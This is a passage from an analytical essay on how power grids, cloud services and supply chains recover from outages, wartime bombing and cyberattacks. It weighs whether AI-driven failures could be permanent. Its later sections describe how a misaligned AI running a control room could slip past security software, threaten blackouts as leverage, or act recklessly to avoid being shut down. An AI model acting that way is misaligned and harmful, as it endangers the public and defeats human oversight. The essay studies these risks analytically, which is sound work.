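Engineers restored the addresses by hand in just over two and a half hours, but the whole outage lasted fourteen and a half. Most of the delay came from the failures that followed. AWS's servers have to check in every few minutes with a management system, which needed DynamoDB. When the database came back, so many servers needed to re-register that their requests expired before the system could process them and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers held back new work and restarted the management machines in batches, and all the servers had re-registered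 by 5:28 a.m.

A backlog of network settings then caused automatic health checks to fail for machines that were working, and the checks took those machines out of service. Engineers eventually switched off this automatic failover so they could use the capacity they already had.

Customers' servers that were already running stayed up throughout, which greatly limited the harm. Similarly, a substation can keep its last settings when it loses contact with the control room.

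### Texas and Puerto Rico

In February 2021, a severe cold spell shut down power stations across Texas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by the US federal energy regulator, FERC, reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity, nearly half the record winter demand, was out of action for over two days. More than 1,000 generating units in the wider region had trouble, and Utility Dive (2021) reports that 57 per cent of them ran on gas and mainly struggled to get fuel. Despite the redundancy that so many units should provide, this was a large-scale common-cause failure, because they all faced the same weather and many relied on the same gas system.

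The state's grid operator, ERCOT, avoided a total collapse by deliberately cutting power to customers. If demand exceeds supply for long, generators slow down and then disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021). Official counts put the storm's deaths at more than 200.

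The Texas grid came within minutes of an uncontrolled blackout, NBC DFW reported. Texas would have needed a black start in freezing weather, with very few connections to other grids. The inquiry asked for a study of whether black-start plants would be available in such cold, the legal news site Mondaq noted. The storm might therefore have both caused the blackout and disabled the plants needed to recover from it.

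Power returned slowly to Puerto Rico after the hurricanes of 2017. Hurricane Irma cut power to about a million people in early September, and two weeks later Hurricane Maria wrecked a grid that U.S. Army engineers described as ageing and fragile. By February 2018, about 75 per cent of customers had electricity, as Nestel (2018) reported for ABC News. After eight months the figure was over 98 per cent, but about 23,000 customers still had no power, according to Bloomberg's *Hurricane Maria damage in Puerto Rico* (2018). Good Morning America reported that the utility announced the end of its repairs after 328 days. The announcement did not cover homes with damaged wiring, whose owners had to fix it and call the utility back.

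Puerto Rico's governor eventually raised Hurricane Maria's official death toll from 64 to 2,975 (Brindley, 2018, *Months After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico Still Struggling*). That figure covers all deaths linked to the hurricane, so it is uncertain how many were due to the power outage, but many of the people who died could not get adequate care because they had no electricity.

Puerto Rico also got back much the same grid it had lost. The repair coordinator told the Miami Herald that federal law allowed disaster money only for restoring the grid to its earlier condition, and many experts thought the rebuilt grid was as fragile as the old one, according to WGBH (2018). The utility was bankrupt, and federal repair help ended while about 16,000 homes still had no electricity. This counts as a recovery, but the island remained about as exposed to storms as before.

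### A bad update, a fire and a flood

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made millions of Windows computers crash, then crash again whenever they restarted. One part of the software used 21 inputs while another supplied 20, a mismatch that The Hacker News (2024) described as the most prominent of several shortcomings. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but some were in hospitals and airlines.

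CrowdStrike soon had a corrected file, but a computer that crashes when it starts often can't download anything, so technicians had to go from machine to machine deleting the bad file. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), over 97 per cent were back online after five days and about 99 per cent after ten.

A fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 destroyed 96 computer systems and stopped 551 others. It began in lithium batteries for the centre's emergency power supply, another case of a backup causing the accident. South Korea had two more government data centres, in Gwangju and Daegu, but only 28 of the 647 Daejeon systems had a standby server that could take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

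*Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that three weeks after the fire, about half of the disrupted systems were working again, out of a revised total of 709, as were 77.5 per cent of the most important ones. One of the destroyed systems was a file store for civil servants that held 858 terabytes. An interior ministry source said it was too big to back up, according to BEST Magazine, a battery-industry publication. Any files that staff had not copied elsewhere were lost.

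Flooding from Hurricane Helene in September 2024 closed a North Carolina factory where Baxter made 60 per cent of America's intravenous (IV) fluids, about 1.5 million bags a day according to Reuters. Hospitals rationed fluids and some paused surgery. The government arranged imports from Europe and Asia and got other factories to increase production (Bettelheim, 2025, *FDA says IV fluid shortage from hurricane is over*). But the bags from China had different labels and instructions (Becker's Hospital Review, *IV fluid shortage expected to ease by December*).

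Baxter had all ten production lines running again by 28 January 2025. The government declared the saline shortage over in August, but Health Care News' *FDA says IV saline shortage is over* (2025) reports that the shortage began in 2018, so the country had already lacked spare capacity for six years before the flood.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Cause | What was redundant | What failed together | What ended it | Duration | Deaths | Lost for good |
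|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Excess voltage | Generators, voltage controls, load shedding | Both mainland grids | Power from neighbours, black starts | About 16 hours | At least 7 | Nothing major known |
| AWS, 2025 | Software bug | Three copies of the address program | All three copies, then dependent services | Manual repair, staged restarts | 14.5 hours | None reported | Nothing major known |
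| Texas, 2021 | Extreme cold | Hundreds of generating units | Power stations and gas supply | Deliberate power cuts, then a thaw | Up to 4 days | Over 200 | Nothing beyond lives |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Two hurricanes | Little; the grid was old and fragile | Most of the island's grid | Mainland crews, federal money | 328 days | 2,975 from all storm effects | Nothing beyond lives |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Separate machines and organisations | 8.5 million Windows devices | A corrected file, repair by hand | 10 days to reach 99% | None confirmed | Nothing major known |
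| South Korea, 2025 | Battery fire | Two other sites, few standby servers | 647 systems | Restarts, rebuilding at another site | Half back after 3 weeks | None in the fire | A file store of 858 terabytes |
| Baxter, 2024 | Flood | Other factories, with 40% of supply | A whole factory | Imports, rationing, repair | 4 months for the factory, 10 for the shortage | No official count | Nothing major known |

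The number of people affected does not reliably predict how long repairs take. Spain and Portugal reconnected nearly 60 million people in under a day, while Puerto Rico needed 328 days to reconnect about 1.5 million customers. The obvious difference is that Puerto Rico's equipment had been knocked down, while the Iberian equipment was undamaged. The Korean fire is almost a controlled comparison, since it stopped hundreds of systems in one building but burned only some of them. Staff could begin restarting the intact systems within two days. The government expected rebuilding the destroyed ones in Daegu to take about four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed*.

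This is fairly good evidence that an AI breakdown would be temporary. If the software running a grid fails but leaves the transformers and turbines intact, the recovery should look more like Spain's than Puerto Rico's. The CrowdStrike outage is a partial exception, because it broke no hardware but still took days to fix, as technicians had to visit so many machines. Software that controls heavy machinery can also damage it, either by mistake or in an attack.

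### Did distance protect anyone?

Geographic spread protected most of Europe during the Iberian blackout of April 2025. The connections to the Iberian grid disconnected automatically, and apart from a small area of France near the border, the rest of the continent had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). France could then help with the restart. This is about the best result one could expect from geographic spread.

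The Texas case is less clear-cut. Texas had few links to neighbouring grids, so its failure was unlikely to spread to them, but they could send it little power. The cold also extended beyond Texas, and grid operators across the region cut off a total of 23,418 MW of demand, about 20,000 MW of it in Texas.

South Korea's sites were geographically spread out, but this helped little because the distant sites were running other services and had no live copies of those lost in the fire. Baxter, by contrast, supplied hospitals all over the United States from a factory in a single North Carolina valley, so a local flood caused a national shortage. Relief came from factories on other continents.

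In all of these cases the physical damage stayed local, and the consequences reached only people who depended on the damaged place. The CrowdStrike update, by contrast, reached machines all over the world because they ran the same program and accepted updates from the same company. Differences in software limited the damage. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, even if they were in the same room as a crashed Windows machine. This is evidence for the value of diverse backups, and a reason not to count two control centres on different continents as separate if one supplier updates both.

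AWS is somewhere in between. It divides its business into regions so that a fault in one shouldn't affect the others, and this mostly worked. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But some people elsewhere in the world couldn't sign in, because part of the login system depended on the Virginia region. A defect in Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, also kept some users in every region from signing in. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but then locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had planned for the account-checking system failing to respond, but it returned invalid data instead.

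Separate grids can have the same weakness even without shared software. In April 2026, another ENTSO-E panel concluded that excess voltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported. The Iberian failure hadn't spread there, but both grids were vulnerable to excess voltage, and the distance between them didn't protect against that.

### Would the same help be available in a wider failure?

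Nearly all of these recoveries involved outside help. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, Puerto Rico received crews and money from the mainland, and American hospitals got supplies from European and Asian factories. A wider failure would take away this help first. If the grids of France and Morocco had failed along with Spain's, Red Eléctrica would have had only its black-start plants, some of which did not start.

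Portugal is the best guide to how a whole continent might restart its grid without outside power, since it managed for about six hours without Spanish electricity. Its two black-start plants eventually worked, so engineers could probably restart a continent this way if the equipment was intact, though more slowly and with more failed attempts. The plants would have to be independent of whatever caused the blackout, and it is doubtful that they were in Texas.

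Spare parts and undamaged equipment would probably survive a software failure, however widespread. After a storm or a war, though, a country can't borrow transformers from neighbours who need them too. The IV shortage ended partly because Baxter's competitors abroad had fluid to sell, and they might not have exported it if hospitals in their own countries had been running out.

Communications fail more easily than people tend to expect. During the Iberian restart, grid operators had trouble reaching some distribution companies and large customers. AWS engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could repair anything else, because the tools relied on the database that had failed. A company whose engineers use an AI system to diagnose faults would have the same difficulty if that system failed.

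Recovery from the CrowdStrike outage also depended on customers' own technicians, who worked around the clock. There were enough of them because most of the world's computers were unaffected. An outage ten times larger would require ten times as many visits to machines from roughly the same number of staff. Some press coverage also blamed the length of the AWS outage on the departure of experienced engineers, although AWS's own summary doesn't address this. It is harder to know whether staff could still do the work after years of automation.

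In all seven cases, the people making repairs could also give commands to the system they were repairing. When AWS decided that its address program was unsafe, for example, it switched the program off worldwide, and nothing tried to stop it. Because this condition held every time, the cases can't show whether recovery depends on it. They were all breakdowns, so they give no evidence about how a capture would end.

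### How much can a run of recoveries prove?

Suppose there have been n comparable crises and none was permanent. Suppose also that each had the same probability p of being permanent, independently of the others. The chance of n recoveries in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians look for the value at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

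(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The last step works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95 per cent upper bound, usually called the rule of three.

| Recoveries with no permanent collapse | Upper bound on the chance that a crisis is permanent |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The seven cases alone can't rule out a one-in-three chance of permanent collapse per crisis. That figure isn't credible, and it is so high mostly because the sample is so small. A longer list would include many more blackouts, shortages and crashes, and might well run into the thousands. But even if the upper bound were 0.3 per cent per crisis, with one crisis a year the chance of at least one permanent collapse within 50 years could be as high as about 14 per cent. The true rate could also be zero.

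The word "comparable" raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose one crisis in 200 is wide enough to take out the neighbours and suppliers who would normally help, and half of these wide crises are permanent. One crisis in 400 would then be permanent, so there would be a 78 per cent chance that 100 crises in a row all ended in recovery. More often than not, the hundred would include no wide crisis at all. People would have an excellent record of recovery even though their next wide crisis had a 50 per cent chance of being permanent.

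The record limits the overall rate at which crises end without recovery, given the mix of crises so far. It doesn't establish how dangerous the rare wide ones are, and it stops being a guide if the mix changes. Christiano's scenario assumes such a change, because putting many functions under similar AI systems would make wide failures a larger share of the total. Anyone relying on past recoveries has to argue that this won't happen, or that wide failures would be recoverable too.

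The crises aren't independent. Utility Dive notes that the 2021 freeze was the fourth time in a decade that cold weather had endangered the American power supply by shutting down generators, after 2011, 2014 and 2018. These events are closer to repeated instances of the same weakness than to separate tests of human resilience.

Texas also raises the problem of how to count near misses. The rule of three counts it as a recovery like any other. The last line of defence did hold, because operators cut off millions of customers in time to save the grid. But several earlier defences had already failed, and the operators had only minutes to spare. Texas had been warned, since investigators made recommendations after the 2011 freeze. A record with many such escapes should worry us more than one in which the first backup always worked, even if both have the same number of permanent collapses.

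Texas narrowly avoided a total blackout of its isolated grid in freezing weather, which could have lasted far longer than Spain's and killed many more people. But the rest of the United States would have been there to help, as it was for Puerto Rico, so Texas doesn't seem to have been close to a lasting catastrophe.

Survivorship bias distorts the record, partly because only places with working institutions produce reports like ENTSO-E's 472-page final report on the Iberian blackout. A country whose electricity supply decayed for years and never fully recovered would be less likely to hold an inquiry, so any list drawn from inquiries will contain too many recoveries.

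If a modern country had permanently lost its grid and its society had failed as a result, its neighbours would have noticed, whereas a worldwide collapse would have left nobody to record it. The absence of such regional cases is therefore evidence that a region can recover while the rest of the world is intact. There is almost no evidence about whether societies can recover from a breakdown that leaves no neighbours intact.

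## Do backups hold against a deliberate attacker?

In the seven breakdowns, nobody was trying to make the damage worse. When the flood closed Baxter's factory, hospitals bought fluid from its competitors, and no one then attacked the competitors. An attacker can pick the weakest point and the worst moment, hit several places at once, and come back while crews are still making repairs.

These choices invalidate much of the arithmetic that makes backups look safe. The three independent control systems in the earlier example would fail together by chance only once in a million demands. But if someone attacks all three at once, and each attack has an 80 per cent chance of success, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three fail, even if the attacks succeed or fail independently.

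An attacker can also choose when to strike. If a grid has no spare capacity for 2 per cent of the year, or about 175 hours, an accident at a random time has a 2 per cent chance of falling within those hours, whereas an attacker can use weather forecasts to wait for them. Persistence also helps, because someone who succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 50.

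Attackers face difficulties too. They often don't know which parts matter most, they run short of weapons or skilled people, and defenders adapt between attacks.

### Random failures and targeted ones

If a few hubs hold a network together, it matters a great deal whether failures are random. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Every node in the first had roughly the same number of links, while in the second most nodes had very few and a handful of hubs had a great many. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained.

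In the network with hubs, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the distances between nodes, because nearly all the removed nodes had few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the distances, and removing about 18 per cent in this way broke the network into disconnected pieces. In the evenly linked network, the distances were nearly the same whether the researchers removed nodes at random or took the best-connected first.

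Albert and colleagues also tested a map of the real internet with 6,209 nodes, and it behaved like the network with hubs. It withstood the random loss of 2.5 per cent of its nodes, more than seven times the failure rate of actual routers. When they removed the best-connected 2.5 per cent instead, the distances between nodes more than tripled, and at about 3 per cent the network broke up. An engineer would have learned very little about an attack on the hubs from years of harmless router failures.

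Electricity, however, doesn't travel like messages on the internet. When a substation fails, the current redistributes across the grid according to physical laws, not just to neighbouring substations, and may overload a line some distance away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether a map of the grid's connections is still a useful guide to its vulnerability. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid using a model of these flows. The map and the model showed similar trends when averaged over many runs, but in individual runs the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.48. Some failures that barely affected the map caused very large blackouts.

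So a map of the connections is a poor guide to any particular blackout, but that doesn't make grids safe from attack. In the same simulations, removing ten nodes at random cut off 20 per cent of demand on average, while removing the ten that carried the most power cut off 72 per cent. Ten nodes were at most 3 per cent of any area's total, since each area had at least 336.

The attacker does need to know which nodes to target. Some earlier researchers had argued that failures at lightly loaded nodes do the most damage, but when Hines and colleagues removed those nodes, the average blackout was only 5 per cent. An attacker who followed the earlier argument would have done less damage than random failures. The simulation also ends when the cascade does, so it can't show how long people would be without power.

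### The bombing of German industry

In the Second World War, the Allies tried to cripple German arms production by bombing the industries they considered essential. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945, reprinted 1987) was the official American inquiry into the results. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned captured officials.

The Survey found no evidence that the bombing raids on Germany's ball-bearing industry had any measurable effect on essential war production. Bearings had seemed an ideal target because so much machinery needs them and about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. After 200 bombers attacked on 17 August 1943, production there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. A second big raid in October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return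 for four months. Germany used the time to spread production over more sites and redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing. It also had large stocks, and most of the machine tools had survived even where the buildings had not.

The campaign against Germany's synthetic oil plants, which began in May 1944, went very differently. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. Germany put up to 350,000 workers on repairs and new sites, and they were quick, but the bombers kept coming back. At Leuna, the largest plant, the contest between repair and attack went like this:

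| Attacks on Leuna | Production resumed | Best recorded output before the next heavy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | After about 10 days | Partial operation |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% |
| 20 July | After 3 days | 35% |
| Seven from 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28% |
| Six heavy attacks in November and December | Not stated | 15% |

The workers restarted Leuna every time, but never got it back to as high a level as before. From the first attack to the end of the war, it averaged 9 per cent of capacity. To do this to one plant, the Allies needed 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, about 50 per cent more than they dropped in the whole ball-bearing campaign.

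Managers could divide ball-bearing production among small workshops, but a synthetic oil plant was one huge connected structure. Other industries also depended on these plants. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant lost its production because it used hydrogen from the oil plant at Leuna. Output of synthetic nitrogen, used in explosives and fertiliser, fell by nearly three-quarters.

The Survey called the attack on railways and canals "the decisive blow". Weekly loadings of rail freight wagons fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Most German industry ran on coal, and by the end most of the country couldn't get any. Of all the bombing campaigns, this one came closest to an attack on a chokepoint function, because almost every factory depended on railways and canals and had no other way to move heavy goods.

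The Allies never made Germany's power grid a main target, partly because they thought Germany could make up for losses in one area by switching power from another. The Survey's investigators concluded that this was wrong. The grid had been short of capacity since the start of the war, and German planners' secret minutes show that they feared the Allies would find out. Losing 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's capacity. Nobody tested how well the grid would have held up, but the Allies' belief in its redundancy seems to have protected it more than its actual redundancy would have done under attack.

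The economic historians Harrison and Voth conclude that the German economy cracked only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they expected. Bombing wasn't the only cause, since Germany was also losing territory to advancing armies. But the oil campaign is worrying for a society that depends on repair. The repair crews at Leuna were skilled, yet they couldn't keep up with the attacks, which stopped only when the war ended.

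### Substitution and its limits

According to a column on the economics website VoxEU, the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1962 and 1963 that planners often thought a good was essential when only certain uses of it were. Many German machines had ball bearings where plain ones would have worked. Once those machines switched, the remaining ball bearings could go to the machines that needed them. Olson criticised methods of choosing targets that assumed output would fall in proportion to supply, so that losing half the bearings would mean losing half of everything made with them.

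His other example was Britain's food supply. Before the war, the country imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, food imports were half what they had been in the war's first months, yet people ate about as many calories as before. Farmers grew more, and rationing covered luxuries but never bread or potatoes.

Olson expected substitution to succeed mainly in rich economies, where any good has plenty of inessential uses, and when an attacker interrupts only part of the supply. He gave German synthetic oil as an example of a case outside these conditions. It was already a substitute for oil that Germany didn't have, and the bombing took away nearly all of it.

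The best modern test of Olson's idea came in 2022, when Russia cut off gas to Germany. Germany had been getting about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. That March, a group of economists predicted that losing it would reduce the country's output by 1 to 3 per cent. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted 6 to 12 per cent, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. Russia reduced deliveries from June and shut the main pipeline at the end of August.

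Three of the optimists reviewed the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). Germany bought gas elsewhere and used about 20 per cent less, with industry cutting its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. The economy shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production of chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 per cent. BASF's head had feared that such losses would cascade to the industries that buy from those producers, but they didn't. The economists were assessing their own forecast, and nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas. But for the 12 per cent forecast to be right, the economy would have had to be on course to grow by about 12 per cent with Russian gas, which nobody believes.

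Moll and colleagues explain the result with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with others. If σ is zero, a 20 per cent loss of gas means a 20 per cent loss of production. If σ is only 0.05, the loss is 2.7 per cent. Let G be the fraction of the usual gas that is left and s the share of gas in total costs. With σ = 0.05, production as a fraction of its normal level is

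Y = [s × G^(−19) + (1 − s)]^(−1/19)

where 19 is (1 − σ)/σ. Setting s at 1 per cent reproduces their figure of 2.7 per cent. The same formula gives these results for other losses:

| Loss of gas | Loss of production if σ = 0 | Loss of production if σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

A little flexibility prevents most of the damage from a 20 per cent loss but almost none from a 90 per cent loss. The formula is crude for losses that large, partly because firms find more substitutes over time, but it fits Olson's warning that the interruption has to be partial. Germany stayed near the top of the table because other countries had gas to sell.

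Many failures of chokepoint functions would initially leave little room for substitution. Spain lost all of its mainland electricity within seconds, whereas Germany had months to find other gas suppliers. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the optimists had been right but pointed out that their forecast assumed working price signals and incentives. When gas becomes expensive, the firms that need it least stop buying it. This depends on people being able to pay each other, so a long failure of the payment system could disable the price mechanism that substitution for everything else relies on.

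### Ukraine's power grid

Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system nearly 6,000 times since the invasion of February 2022, by the Ukrainian energy ministry's count. It is probably the hardest test any modern grid has faced. These are approximate figures for the generating capacity that Ukraine had available:

| Date | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 38 GW |
| A year later | 19 GW |
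| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Expected before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| January 2026 | 11 GW |

The figures for the first three dates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the fourth from Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026) and the last from the Kyiv Independent (2026). They may not all cover the same plants, and the early losses include power stations that Russia occupied. Peak winter demand is about 18 GW, so repairs had restored almost enough capacity to meet it when the new strikes came.

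Those strikes destroyed or damaged about 9 GW of capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had before the winter, according to OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by a Warsaw research institute. Some power cuts lasted more than 24 hours, and on 31 January failures cascaded through seven Ukrainian regions and into Moldova. But the grid never collapsed permanently, and by mid-March some days had no restrictions. The energy minister said that over 14,000 workers had rebuilt 4 GW by 4 April, although a month earlier his ministry had described most of this as only partially restored.

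Imports covered about 20 per cent of Ukraine's electricity use during the winter, and the nuclear power stations, which the strikes had not damaged, produced most of the rest. Ukraine could also shoot down many of the drones and cruise missiles. The drones that get through generally carry too little explosive to destroy a large plant, so crews can usually repair the damage within hours. Ballistic missiles are a bigger problem. Ukraine has only one type of interceptor that can stop them, and OSW expects these interceptors to be in short supply.

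Fuel supplies held up best. Ukraine's only working refinery was seriously damaged in 2022 and probably closed for good in 2025, but traders brought in petrol and diesel from so many places that imports rose by 8 per cent in 2025. Heating did much worse because hot water can't be imported. Kyiv heats its apartment blocks from a few large plants, and several times about 6,000 of its 11,000 blocks lost heat for days, affecting some 2 million people. In early February, Russia destroyed one of the plants, leaving about 1,100 blocks with no heat supply.

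As at Leuna, plants that crews repair successfully can be attacked again. OSW warns that Russia might hold back over the summer and strike the repaired plants in autumn, too late for Ukraine to rebuild them before winter. Ukraine's government plans to add 1.5 GW from small plants across the country, much as Germany dispersed its ball-bearing production. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate from the World Bank and others that rebuilding the whole energy sector would cost nearly $91 billion.

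Ukraine is strong evidence that a modern society can live through years of deliberate attacks on its grid, but weaker evidence about a worldwide attack, because Ukraine's neighbours had electricity to spare. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop selling it electricity during a dispute over Russian oil, though neither carried out the threat.

### Why cyberattacks have done less damage

A cyberattack on a grid doesn't require the missiles or air force that bombing it would. But computer attacks have not decided wars, though some analysts in the 1990s expected them to. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), attributes this to a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity is how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach. Control is how far the attacker commands the target system and the effects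 that follow.

The trade-off arises because hackers have to get into someone else's system secretly and make it do things its owners don't want. If they hurry, they tend to have weaker effects and less control, and if they seek very large effects, they tend to lose speed and control. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he concluded that the strategic value of such operations will be modest.

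The cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off applies wherever an operation depends on secretly exploiting a system, so cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, ending a civilisation is one of the goals they are least suited to.

An attack on Poland fits his theory fairly well. On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, the only aim was destruction. The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating power. The attackers had spent a long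 time inside the heating plant's network and had stolen sensitive information, but security software blocked them when they tried to wipe the plant's computers.

In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and the equipment that treats its water. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short and nobody lost heat. Investigators took over three months to work out how the attackers had got in, and found that the weakness was common in Poland and probably abroad.

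CERT Polska attributes the attack to a group with links to Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blame a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers chose the season well and hit dozens of sites on the same day, as expected in a deliberate attack, but their long preparation achieved very little. The defences that worked were quite ordinary. Local equipment at the farms kept running without instructions, and people at the smaller plant noticed the trouble and knew what to do. Operators could lose either defence by automating the sites in a way that required a constant connection or left nobody on duty.

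### Which limits would AI relax?

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of AI and infrastructure security, that advanced AI makes attacks cheaper, lets more people attempt them and leaves defenders less time to respond. The review organises findings from other research and doesn't measure the size of these effects.

Speed is probably the one of Maschmeyer's three constraints that AI would relax most. Much of the slow work in an intrusion is reading about unfamiliar systems, searching for weaknesses and writing code, all of which language models can do. AI could also increase intensity, because a team of ten people can only handle so many targets at once, whereas someone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a program.

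Control is likely to be harder to improve. An attacker who wants a particular effect has to know how a particular plant will react, and often can't test the attack without alerting the staff. Simulations by Hines and colleagues show that a plausible theory about a grid can be badly misleading. An AI attacker would also need this information, and some of it may exist only on paper or in the memories of the plant's staff.

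Attackers also face a physical limit, since cleverer software doesn't by itself give them a way to destroy a thousand transformers. Bombs and missiles destroyed buildings and machinery at Leuna and at Kyiv's heating plants. Most cyberattacks leave the machinery intact, as the Iberian blackout did, so repairs should be quicker.

Defenders can use AI too, and Thapa and colleagues recommend automated detection that works as fast as the attack. But they point out that infrastructure operators run old equipment continuously and have few chances to test changes. A software company may be able to install a new defence the same afternoon, while a power station might have to wait for its next maintenance shutdown. Attackers don't have to wait, so the grid could be worse off for years even if AI helps both sides equally in principle.

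Defenders' adoption of AI may matter more than attackers' skill. Thapa and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, warn that organisations sharing an AI model or supplier also share its weaknesses. An attacker who could send an update as widely as CrowdStrike did would have speed and intensity, though perhaps not much control.

Maschmeyer's theory also assumes that the attacker is an outsider. The trade-off exists because breaking in and staying hidden take a lot of work. A misaligned system that people have put in charge of a control room doesn't have to break in. It already has permission to give commands and detailed records of how the equipment behaves, and nobody is surprised to see it issuing instructions. It would still have to hide its intentions. But the security software that stopped the attack on the Polish heating plant looks for programs that shouldn't be there, so it would be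 much less useful against an authorized system. The delegation in premise 1 of the chokepoint argument could therefore relax all three constraints at once, even for a system that is no better at hacking than a person.

### Why a misaligned system might leave the grid alone

A system with that much access would still need a reason to destroy the power grids, and it would have a strong reason not to. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need constant electricity and, eventually, replacement parts. A system that permanently brought down the grids would stop working once the backup generators ran out of fuel. If it wanted influence over the future, as the systems in Christiano's scenario do, it would do better to keep the power on, and might gain more by threatening a blackout than by causing one.

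None of the attackers in these historical cases had this problem. The Allies didn't need Germany's oil plants to fly their bombers, and Russia doesn't get its electricity from Ukraine. Their campaigns are therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker can do to infrastructure than of what a misaligned AI system would choose to do.

There are exceptions. A misaligned system might try to cut off cities while protecting a few data centres, although those would still need fuel and spare parts from a collapsing economy. If it expected people to shut it down anyway, it would have little to lose and might be reckless. It might also cause a small failure on purpose and misjudge how far it would spread. If robots could one day run power stations and make chips, the system would no longer need human workers, but it would still need the power stations. People who use AI to attack another country's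 grid don't have this reason to hold back, because they can keep their own computers running at home.

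## Can people take over when the automation is gone?

Manual fallback means that people do the work of failed software by hand. Unlike repair, such as restoring crashed computers after the CrowdStrike update or rebuilding bombed power plants in Ukraine, it keeps the service running while the automation is still broken. If manual fallback works well enough, premise 5 of the chokepoint argument (no recovery) fails, because people would have as long as they needed to fix or replace the software.

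Manual fallback has five requirements:

- Physical controls that work without software, such as a lever on a circuit breaker or a wheel on a water valve.
- Enough people who know how to use them, for every site and every shift.
- Information about the state of the system. Someone about to reconnect a power line needs to know whether it is damaged and whether a colleague is working on it.
- Communications that don't run through whatever has failed.
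- Time to act before equipment is damaged or supplies run out.

People are physically too slow to take over some jobs. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing a power grid within milliseconds. The fallback for those jobs has to be simpler automation, and the question is again whether it is independent of the system it replaces.

### Ukraine's substations in 2015

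On 23 December 2015, hackers used the control software of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that at least 27 substations went offline and that the true number was probably higher. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a study for a US industrial cybersecurity programme, puts the number at over 50.

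The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, and they tried to prevent a quick recovery. They locked operators out of their workstations and wiped computers, so staff couldn't see what was happening on the grid. They also installed faulty software on the devices that pass commands to the substations, so remote control would stay broken even after the companies repaired their computers. At one company they set the backup power supply to switch off during the blackout, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

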